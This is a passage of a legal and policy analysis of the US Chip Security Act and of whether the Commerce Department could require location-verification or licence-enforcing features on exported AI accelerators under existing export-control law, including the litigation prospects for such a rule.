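A chip mandate would start with much more leverage than key recovery did because AI chips have so few suppliers. A bank that disliked American encryption in 1998 could choose among hundreds of foreign products. The German company Brokat took half of the European internet banking market within about four years, helped by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A buyer who dislikes a US requirement on AI chips has few alternatives to those made by TSMC, apart from Huawei's limited output.

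Accelerators are also much harder to copy than encryption software. Philip Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP for Americans in the early 1990s, and it quickly spread around the world without an export licence. Customs investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. A smuggler has to obtain and move every accelerator. The firmware is easier to copy, so if someone made a version without the licence check and the chips accepted it, it could spread as quickly as PGP did. A mandate would therefore depend on chips rejecting firmware that their maker had not signed.

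The third comparison is less favourable, because Americans could legally use any encryption at home throughout the 1990s, with or without key recovery. An export rule on accelerators would leave a similar gap, since neither a sale inside the United States nor a delivery from Taiwan to an American data centre is an export. Encryption companies often sold the weaker export version at home as well, to avoid making two products. Chip makers would have less reason to do this if the feature were only firmware, because a second version would cost them little. Smugglers could then buy chips in the United States that lack the feature meant to stop smuggling.

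## The Chip Security Act

Under the key-recovery rules of the 1990s, a company could omit key recovery and apply for an ordinary licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would remove that choice for AI chips. Once its rules took effect, a company could lawfully sell a powerful accelerator abroad only if an approved mechanism could show whether the chip had gone to a forbidden country. The mechanism could be software on the chip or an inspector who visits the data centre and counts the chips.

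### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Bill Foster.

The May 2025 text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before it went abroad. Commerce also had to assess stronger mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification", which checks what a chip is computing, and ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two more years.

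Most of the changes that softened the bill came early. In July 2025, a draft replacement from the U.S. House of Representatives, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), moved the first deadline to one year, accepted audits and removed both of those stronger methods from the assessment. By August, an amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required only a mechanism that "permits location verification".

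The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In the clauses that Rehman quotes, this version replaces the specific requirement for location verification with a requirement for a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga changed this qualification again on 28 June, when he filed the bill as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the requirement must be consistent with recommendations that Commerce will write.

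| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must establish | Where the chip is | Whether it has gone illegally to a destination of concern | The same |
| Limit on the requirement | Feasible techniques | Feasible techniques, as far as practicable | Feasible techniques, consistent with Commerce's recommendations |
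| Could an audit be enough? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

A "destination of concern" in the June text is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A mechanism could meet this test without tracking a chip closely. If a thief moved an H100 from Munich to Warsaw, for example, the mechanism would only have to confirm that the chip had not gone to China or another destination of concern.

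### Which chips the bill covers

The May 2025 bill defined its central term, "covered integrated circuit product", as chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in ECCN 4A090, some related ".z" entries, and products under similar or successor classifications. The June text adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". That phrase might let Commerce include a chip like the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just below the 3A090 thresholds.

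The June text is also narrower in that it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors and the chips that route traffic in networks. It would also leave out a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, although that card is fast enough to fall under 3A090.

The requirement applies to covered products "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country". The bill takes its definitions of these three terms from the Export Control Reform Act, which defines them for items subject to its controls. Another rule must therefore bring the chip under US jurisdiction first. For an accelerator made in Taiwan, that is usually the foreign direct product rule. The June text relies on this rule but does not mention it.

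An H100 going from Taiwan to a German carmaker shows how the two fit together:

1. TSMC makes the chip from US design files on US machines, so 734.9(h) makes it subject to the EAR wherever it is going.
2. Sending it from Taiwan to Germany is a reexport.
3. Under the November 2026 rule, the sale needs no licence.
4. The bill would still require a mechanism, because its requirement depends on the reexport and applies with or without a licence.

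For anyone who wants a feature on every chip, the bill would fill the gap that the November rule left, because it makes the feature a direct legal requirement instead of a licence condition. But the bill still depends on regulations that BIS can change. If BIS returned to the 2023 destination scope, the German carmaker's chip would fall outside the EAR and probably outside the Act.

Supporters tend to describe the Act as narrower than its text. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but many of the chips the text covers would leave from Taiwan and never enter the United States.

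The July 2025 draft explicitly authorised Commerce to issue "a Foreign Direct Product Rule" for covered chips if this was necessary to prevent diversion or to keep American chips competitive. The second purpose makes sense if American designers expected to lose customers to foreign rivals whose chips had no tracking. A direct product rule would extend the tracking requirement to any rival that relied on US design tools or on plants with US machines. Later drafters may have dropped the clause because 734.9(h) already covers foreign designs.

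The draft also let Commerce waive the Act's requirements if it had issued such a rule and untracked foreign chips were still a problem. The June text keeps a waiver but makes it harder to use. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its existing export powers have not solved the problem. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver provides for the possibility that a mandate could fail commercially if a producer outside effective US control, such as Huawei, sold enough unrestricted chips.

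TSMC would not have to fit or check the mechanism, because the June text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirement to companies that only fabricate chips to other companies' designs. The duty would fall mainly on designers like Nvidia, and it is easier to enforce against an American designer than a Chinese one. Leaving out foundries also gives up the method that worked best against Huawei, in which foundries refused orders because they feared US penalties.

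### Four ways to comply

A "chip security mechanism" is "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The May 2025 bill stopped there. The June text adds examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
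- ping-based location checks through a trusted "landmark" server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

A US company that wants to use attestations has to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit the large American cloud companies. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might accept an attestation from an American company's data centre in Malaysia but require pings from a local competitor's.

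Audits are the weakest of these methods. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, and an operator with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The smuggler in Malaysia who installed chips only to fool inspectors exploited much the same weakness. Pings are harder to defeat, but the June text would not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware.

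The requirement could also apply to older chips. If a Malaysian company sold its used H100s to a buyer in Malaysia after the rules took effect, the sale would be an in-country transfer and the chips would need a mechanism. Nvidia's monitoring tool cannot cryptographically prove the identity of chips of that generation, so the seller might have to arrange an audit. Chips that stayed with the same owner for the same use would not need a mechanism.

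Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered product abroad, and this record could turn out to be as important as the mechanisms. Under the May 2025 bill, it could demand information for the record only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. The June text extends that power to anyone, potentially including TSMC, who is involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Without this change, the record would miss many of the chips that go to countries such as Germany without a licence.

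An operator in Germany might then have to tell the US government where its computers are and who uses them, which could conflict with local law. Commerce would have to explain in its proposed regulations how the requirements apply in countries that have data privacy laws or that require companies to keep certain data inside the country (data localisation). It could be flexible where those laws call for it. The text doesn't cover what happens if a country forbids the reporting altogether.

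### The timetable

The June text sets a series of deadlines. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | What Commerce does | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publishes proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Issues the final rule with the first requirement | 31 December 2027 |
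| Two years, then annually for three years | Assesses stronger mechanisms and reports on them | From 31 December 2028 |
| Two years after an assessment | May require stronger mechanisms | By 31 December 2030, after the first assessment |

The first requirement can use only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. If engineers developed a better method in 2027, Commerce would probably have to leave it for the second stage. The June text makes that stage optional, whereas the May 2025 bill obliged Commerce to require any stronger mechanism it found appropriate.

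Rehman objects that some of these periods are longer than the time that may remain before AI becomes extremely capable. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. A supplier can also act without waiting for a final rule, at least for some customers, as Nvidia did when it decided to require its monitoring tool at foreign neoclouds.

Breaking the new rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, with the same penalties. The bill would also adopt that act's exemption from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency rules in court. A chip maker that thought Commerce had chosen an unworkable mechanism might therefore have more success asking Congress to change it than suing.

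### Whether Commerce could make a chip stop

The June text does not expressly authorise Commerce to require chips that can be disabled. If a ping or an audit suggested that a chip had gone to China, the final rule could require someone to tell BIS. The chip would keep running while BIS investigated, and the Megaspeed investigation has taken more than two years.

The original bill gave Commerce more scope to require the disabling of smuggled chips. Commerce would have had to require a method that modifies the functionality of a smuggled chip if it found one appropriate, and this could have included slowing the chip down or switching it off. The July 2025 draft deleted the language on modifying functionality and added a clause on kill switches, which remains in the June text.

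Under this clause, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would let a chip work only inside an approved area. The clause means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require these features, not that it is forbidding Commerce from doing so. Another clause preserves Commerce's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and whether those powers already cover chip features is a separate question.

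An ambitious Commerce Department might try to use the second stage to require offline licensing, which prevents unauthorised use by making a chip slow down or stop when its permission runs out. The June text directs the department to examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and then lets it require enhanced mechanisms.

This reading is possible but strained. The second stage is supposed to improve the mechanisms from the first, which exist to detect diversion. The drafters also removed the one phrase that clearly pointed towards disabling chips, and a court could take that as a sign that they did not want chips disabled. An administration that relied on the Act for a kill switch would be taking a serious legal risk.

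Nvidia opposes any such feature. It told Reuters that its chips contain no kill switch, and in August 2025 it published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, who argued that chips should never have one and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Reber distinguished kill switches from optional software that the owner controls. Nvidia's monitoring tool was software of that kind until the company made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. The tool still cannot switch a chip off.

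### Feasibility and trust

Supporters argue mainly that existing enforcement cannot keep up with smugglers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill the day before the committee met because it would make export controls more effective and keep advanced chips from US adversaries. A letter published by Sen. Tom Cotton's office calls export enforcement "notoriously challenging" and cites past smuggling cases, but accepts that "no tool is foolproof". Nvidia no longer disputes that the problem exists. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

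Some companies also expect to profit. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies predict "increased sales, faster export approvals" and access to new markets. The bill gives some basis for this hope, since Commerce would have to report any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that carry the mechanisms, though it would not have to relax any controls.

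The main trade associations oppose the bill. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers in a joint letter to evaluate the technology with industry and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology before imposing any requirement.

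Foster has challenged the claim about feasibility. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026, in which he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

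Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in presenting it as practical, but his account fits what Nvidia did next. Less than three weeks later, the company announced compulsory monitoring of foreign neoclouds. Neuffer's objection was to mechanisms on the chip, and the version that the committee approved later that month accepts audits and attestations, which need nothing on the chip. It is now hard to argue that companies cannot comply.

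The word "untested" is more accurate. A tool that reports accurately for a cooperative customer may fail against a smuggler who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time to extract its keys. The bill defers much of this problem to the second stage, when Commerce would estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale.

Opponents also worry about how a mandate would look abroad. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* concedes that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing US control over American AI technology. This resembles the 1990s complaint that foreign firms told customers American encryption had a back door. The worry may be partly right even if the mechanisms work as described, because a foreign buyer would have to trust future US governments as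 well as the present one. It is weaker for audits, which put no new code on the chip.

### Status on 9 December 2026

The bill's best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its 2027 version by 216 votes to 212, Williams (2026) reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That month, Senate leaders prepared to add the Chip Security Act to their version, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Sen. Jim Banks's official website. They also planned to add the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

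In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was still only under consideration for the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to Newsroom America. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three chip bills.

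The House Rules Committee then posted a text for the final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary from the next morning, lists two chip provisions in the bill. One limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the volume that US customers receive. The other requires Commerce to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. The summary does not mention location checks or other security mechanisms, but it is short and concentrates on sales to China. As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was probably in the posted text, given the leaders' agreement, but this was unconfirmed.

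Foster said in the November interview that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. This check would be a licence-enforcing feature, which the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require.

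## Whether Commerce could require the feature under existing law

The Chip Security Act would leave Commerce's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in place. If those powers already cover licence-enforcing features, Commerce could require them without waiting for Congress. A government lawyer could make a reasonable case that they do. That case is strongest for chips whose sale already needs a licence, and weakest for a chip going to an ordinary buyer in Germany.

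### The case for acting alone

The argument has four steps:

1. ECRA directs the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Section 734.9(h) treats nearly all leading accelerators as such items, wherever they are going.
2. The Commerce Secretary can require licences for controlled items. ECRA does not confine this power to particular countries, so BIS could bring back a worldwide licence requirement.
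3. The Secretary can attach conditions to licences, and these can bind foreign companies as well as American ones.
4. One condition could be that the chip stops working when its permission lapses, because this helps to keep the chip with the user and the use that BIS approved.

The powers in the first three steps come from sections 4812 and 4813 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 4813 contains three more that would help. Commerce can require "measures for compliance" with export controls. It can require companies to identify controlled items where feasible, which is a better basis for requiring a serial number or an attestation than an off switch. It can also take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, unless another law prohibits it. This last power is limited, because BIS would still have to connect the feature to the control of exports.

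ECRA does not define when a foreign-made item is subject to US jurisdiction. Teter argues that the phrase covers only the jurisdiction the United States already had, so BIS cannot enlarge it by regulation. The direct product rule was almost sixty years old when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, but Congress had seen only the narrow version. The 2024 statute on Iran is better evidence for BIS. It adopts BIS's technology and plant routes and extends the plant route to machines built outside the United States. Congress is unlikely to have copied a method it thought unlawful, but the statute covers only one country.

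The worldwide licence requirement is harder to justify. ECRA's statement of policy allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military at the expense of US security, or to serve important foreign policy goals. BIS decided in November 2026 that ordinary German buyers did not need a licence. It could reverse that decision if, for example, investigators found smugglers moving chips through Germany. Its case would be weaker if it wanted the requirement mainly so that it could attach conditions to licences, although this was one of its stated reasons in January 2025.

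The fourth step is the most doubtful, because no export, reexport or transfer occurs when the digital licence of a chip in a Frankfurt data centre expires and the chip stops working. Congress let the president control some other activities, but only those of US persons and only in connection with a short list that includes nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military or intelligence services. That power does not cover a German company's use of a chip it already owns.

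BIS could answer that export licences have always depended on what the buyer will do later. ECRA lets Commerce restrict exports for particular end uses, and a buyer that promises not to use a chip for missile design accepts a limit on what it does after delivery. On this view, the feature only enforces the promise. This is a good answer if the buyer has a licence with a stated use, but it doesn't help much if the buyer never needed a licence and promised nothing.

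### Three ways to write the requirement

BIS could write the requirement as a condition on individual licences, as an exception for chips with the feature, or as a new classification for chips without it.

**A condition on one licence** would need no new regulation. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 750*, a licence covers the items, uses and parties described in the application, unless a condition narrows it. The company that receives the licence is responsible for meeting the conditions, except those directed at someone else, and must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. BIS can also require the company to get their written acknowledgement.

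The licensing procedure gives BIS plenty of opportunity to bargain. BIS's deadline for deciding an application stops running while the applicant considers proposed conditions. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. BIS could therefore tell Nvidia that it would reconsider refusing a large sale to the Gulf if Nvidia supplied firmware with offline licensing. Nvidia could decline, but it would probably lose the sale.

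Such a condition may not last as long as the chip. Under section 750.7(i), a licence condition stops binding sellers and foreign buyers once the same item can go to the same place without a licence. For example, BIS might approve a sale to a Malaysian company in 2027 on condition that the chips need a new digital licence every month, then drop the export licence requirement for Malaysia in 2028. The company could then ask Nvidia for firmware without the check. BIS could still punish violations from before the change, but it could no longer require the feature.

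Under a licence exception, BIS would require a licence for accelerators in general but waive it for chips with the feature. The exception would apply to every sale that met its terms. ECRA expressly allows exceptions that further its objectives, and BIS suggested something similar in October 2023. The exception could also require buyers to sign a certificate, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, and to promise not to disable the feature. But BIS would first have to restore the licence requirement for countries like Germany.

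**A new classification** would make the feature part of the definition of the item. BIS could divide 3A090.a into chips that stop without a valid digital licence and chips that keep running. It could then require an export licence for all destinations for chips that keep running, and leave the November 2026 requirements in place for chips that stop. A German carmaker could buy an H100 with the feature as easily as it can now, but a seller of the ordinary version would have to apply to BIS and expect a refusal. Nvidia would have a strong reason to put the feature in every chip it exports, even though it would not be legally required to.

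| | Condition on one licence | Exception for chips with the feature | New class for chips without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power in ECRA | To impose conditions on licences | To create exceptions to licensing | To list controlled items and require licences |
| Would it affect sales to Germany? | Only if BIS restored the licence requirement | Only if BIS restored the licence requirement | Yes, for chips without the feature |
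| Does the buyer promise to keep the feature on? | Yes, if the licence says so | Yes, if the exception requires it | No |
| Must the president notify Congress first? | No | Yes | Yes |

The classification has the best legal footing of the three for a worldwide rule, because deciding which items need a licence is the core of BIS's work. It is weaker once the chip has been sold. The German carmaker would have signed nothing, and if its engineers disabled the check in the same data centre, they would not have exported or transferred the chip, so BIS might find it hard to identify a violation. A mandate in this form would therefore depend heavily on chips that resist tampering.

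Section 4821 of the U.S. Code requires the president to notify two congressional committees in advance of any amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons for it, but the committees cannot veto the amendment.

### Export control or product standard

A chip maker's best argument on the statute would be that Congress gave Commerce power over exports but no general power to design products. When Congress wants an agency to set product standards, it usually says so, as it did when it directed the Transportation Department to set safety standards for cars. ECRA has no such provision for chips. Opponents could also point to the pending bill, whose sponsors evidently thought that Commerce needed new instructions.

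BIS could reply that export controls already influence chip design. No rule required Nvidia to make the slower H20, but without it the company would have lost most of its Chinese sales. A classification based on the licence-enforcing feature would create the same kind of incentive, and the key-recovery rules of 1996 are a partial precedent. However, a performance threshold measures how dangerous a chip could be regardless of who has it. The lack of a licence-enforcing feature matters only if the chip reaches the wrong hands, so its connection to security is looser, though a judge could still accept both as reasons to require a licence.

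Some of the policy limits in ECRA also count against a mandate:

- Commerce must keep evaluating how controls affect US technological leadership and competitiveness, and apply the results so as to avoid harming that leadership.
- Unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. ECRA also notes that such controls work less well for items that are widely available from foreign sources.
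- Commerce can use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy statement.

Of these considerations, competitiveness is the most serious for a chip mandate. Nvidia could argue that foreign customers would distrust American chips with an off switch, and BIS could reply that the feature would let it approve sales it now refuses. ECRA requires BIS to weigh the effect on competitiveness but does not prescribe a result. The passage on foreign availability matters little while so few companies can make leading accelerators, though it would matter more if Huawei began exporting in large numbers.

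A court would probably not take the requirement to further "all of the objectives" literally. The objectives include tight controls, competitive US companies, close coordination with allies and a predictable system. Hardly any export control serves all of these at once, so a literal reading would invalidate much of the EAR.

Teter uses several of these provisions to argue that the Entity List versions of the direct product rule exceed what ECRA allows. In Teter's reading, Congress authorised a list of foreign organisations connected with specific dangers, such as weapons, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, not a near-total embargo on consumer goods for hundreds of companies. Teter adds that courts should interpret ECRA to fit international law where the text permits, and that Congress would have said so if it had meant to control nearly every foreign product with a chip in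 it.

Most of this does not apply to 734.9(h), which covers only powerful chips. Teter accepts that international law would probably defer to a government that identified particular items as threats, even if that government restricted sales to many buyers. The argument about the purposes of the Entity List does not apply to a chip classification.

The argument about jurisdiction is harder to dismiss, since 734.9(h) also regulates sales between foreigners. Teter's evidence of motive is also relevant. The government suspended a rule on affiliates of listed companies in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, which Teter takes as a sign that it was using export controls for economic bargaining. The payments attached to chip sales in China are open to the same criticism.

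### The H20 and H200 payments

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. The payment has no obvious connection to what the chips can do or who will use them, so the deal is a useful test of how much the government can obtain through licensing.

Under the U.S. Code, ECRA forbids Commerce to charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Several former officials cited this ban in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A BIS official told the publication that the licences did not explicitly list the revenue payment as a condition. The government could also say that it was taking a share of later sales rather than charging for an application. Neither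 point is very convincing if the companies could not have got the licences without agreeing to pay. If the payment was voluntary, BIS could not treat a failure to pay as a breach of the licence.

The government structured the H200 arrangement more carefully. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The licensing rule that followed in January does not mention a payment. It offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, after a laboratory there has tested samples from each shipment. Chips sent directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

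An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China. The government announced a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips at about the same time. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect money without breaking the ban on licence fees. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* reports that critics still regard the tariff as an unlawful fee, while supporters defend it as an exercise of national security powers. The supporters have the better legal argument because another statute provides for such tariffs, though the critics are probably right that its purpose is to collect a fee.

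The January rule also sets terms that extend well beyond the chip. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the sale will not delay orders from US customers and that foundries will not divert capacity from chips for American users. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission. The cap on sales to China depends on past sales to Americans. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, which would allow about 850,000 to go to China.

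A licence-enforcing feature is closer to the usual purpose of export control than a payment or a promise about factory capacity is. No provision of ECRA forbids it, but Congress specifically banned licence fees. If BIS can lawfully impose the January terms, it can probably require such a feature in chips for China.

The payments also show how a legally doubtful demand can go unchallenged in court. Nvidia and AMD were the companies most directly affected, but winning a lawsuit might have ended their Chinese sales. They could have similar reasons to accept a legally doubtful requirement to add a chip feature.

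### Who could sue

A company would normally challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish most proposed rules for comment and lets courts strike down rules that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's powers. Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from both the comment requirement and this court review. The older export control statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that statute as final and unreviewable.

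Despite the exemption, a plaintiff can still claim that BIS acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. The test is demanding, and appears on Justia's page on *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) and more fully in a quotation by Teter. Congress must not have expressly ruled out judicial review, and the plaintiff must have no other procedure for raising the claim. The agency must also have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

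FedEx failed to meet this test in 2022, when it challenged Commerce's power to penalise it for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, compared an ultra vires claim to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and upheld Commerce's position. According to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the court relied on the statute's text, its own precedents and deference to the executive on national security.

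Later that month, the same court refused to suspend the Entity List listing of Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang and which Commerce had listed over alleged forced labour (D.C. Circuit, 2022). In considering whether ECRA allows export restrictions on organisations that violate human rights, the court relied partly on Commerce's power to take "any other action as is necessary". Teter calls this a poor reading of the statute. The decision doesn't settle whether BIS can require a chip feature, because it came at a preliminary stage and human rights are among ECRA's stated purposes. But a court that reads the clause this broadly would probably be sympathetic to BIS.

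Nvidia would have trouble finding a specific prohibition to cite. The duty to consider competitiveness is mandatory but vague, and the passage on unilateral controls sets out only what BIS "should" do. By contrast, a company that refused to pay for a licence could cite the ban on fees, which is the kind of prohibition the test requires.

Recent Supreme Court decisions offer little help to anyone challenging such a requirement. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but it based that ruling on a part of the Administrative Procedure Act from which Congress exempted BIS. In 2025, in a case about storing nuclear waste, it took a narrow view of ultra vires claims, which allege that an agency exceeded its legal authority.

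A challenger could raise two constitutional claims besides the free-speech arguments from the encryption cases. The first is that ECRA violates the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it hands over power. Courts rarely strike down a statute on this ground, and ECRA's long list of purposes almost certainly meets the requirement. The doctrine is more useful to a challenger as a reason to read "any other action" narrowly.

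The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. Courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the regulation. Nvidia would have a weak claim over firmware it had to add to future chips. A US company that had spent $1 billion on unrestricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia would have a stronger claim if BIS later made those chips stop working. Even if the company won, it would receive compensation and the rule would stay in force. Teter considers a takings claim over the Entity List provisions almost certainly premature.

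Companies could also wait for BIS to penalise them. Teter suggests that they could then challenge how BIS applies its rules, because ECRA's exemption does not cover certain penalty proceedings. However, the provision that Teter cites as guaranteeing judicial review is in the part of the statute on foreign boycotts, so it may not protect an ordinary exporter.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

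On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on a phrase that lets the president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. By six votes to three, the Court found that the ordinary power to regulate does not include the power to tax.

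The ruling weakens the legal basis for the H20 payments. IEEPA lets the president regulate exports as well as imports, and the Court pointed out that the Constitution expressly forbids taxes on exports. If "regulate" included taxation, IEEPA would be partly unconstitutional. The same reasoning applies to ECRA, which also refers to regulating exports. The ruling threatens the H200 tariff less, because the Court distinguished IEEPA from the national security tariff statute, which explicitly mentions duties.

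Requiring a chip feature raises no revenue and is regulation in the ordinary sense. The ruling's use of the "major questions" doctrine could cause BIS more trouble. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a step of great economic and political importance. Chief Justice Roberts applied it to the tariffs and rejected an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. He also counted against the government the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century.

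A mandatory off switch in the world's leading AI chips would plausibly be a major question, and BIS has not required one in the eight years since Congress passed ECRA. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the tariff opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. The three other justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. A challenge to a chip mandate based on the doctrine would therefore need at least two more votes.

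The two kinds of case also differ in procedure. The justices decided for themselves what IEEPA meant, and the businesses that sued did not have to identify a specific prohibition that the president had violated. A chip maker suing BIS over an ECRA rule probably would have to identify one. The ruling shows that the Court will resist a president who claims broad economic power, even on national security grounds, but it does not remove the obstacles that defeated FedEx.

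The decision also leaves the rest of IEEPA available. IEEPA lets the president regulate the "use" and "holding" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and "direct and compel" certain actions. These powers fit a chip that stops working in a foreign data centre better than ECRA's do. To use them, the president would have to declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that came largely from abroad. A government that wanted a firmer legal basis for the feature might cite both statutes.

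### Lawful, or only hard to overturn

In most areas of regulation, a rule that exceeds an agency's powers is likely to lose in court, but under ECRA it may survive, because a judge who thinks BIS has misread the statute may still find that it violated no clear prohibition. A prediction that the courts would leave a chip mandate in place is therefore fairly weak evidence that Congress authorised it.

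A condition on sales to China or the Gulf is probably lawful and hard to overturn, provided that the feature helps prevent diversion or misuse, because BIS could refuse those sales outright and ECRA expressly allows conditions. The new classification is less clearly lawful. It uses BIS's normal powers, but BIS would need evidence that unrestricted chips pose a security risk even when they go to ordinary buyers in friendly countries. Either way, the classification would probably survive a lawsuit.

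The gap between what Congress authorised and what a court might leave in force is widest for a direct order. BIS might skip licensing and forbid anyone to ship an accelerator without the feature, relying on its power to require compliance measures and take other necessary action. This would turn two supporting clauses into a general power to set product standards, which is probably more than Congress authorised. Yet the D.C. Circuit's approach in 2022 gives BIS a fair chance of keeping even this rule in force.

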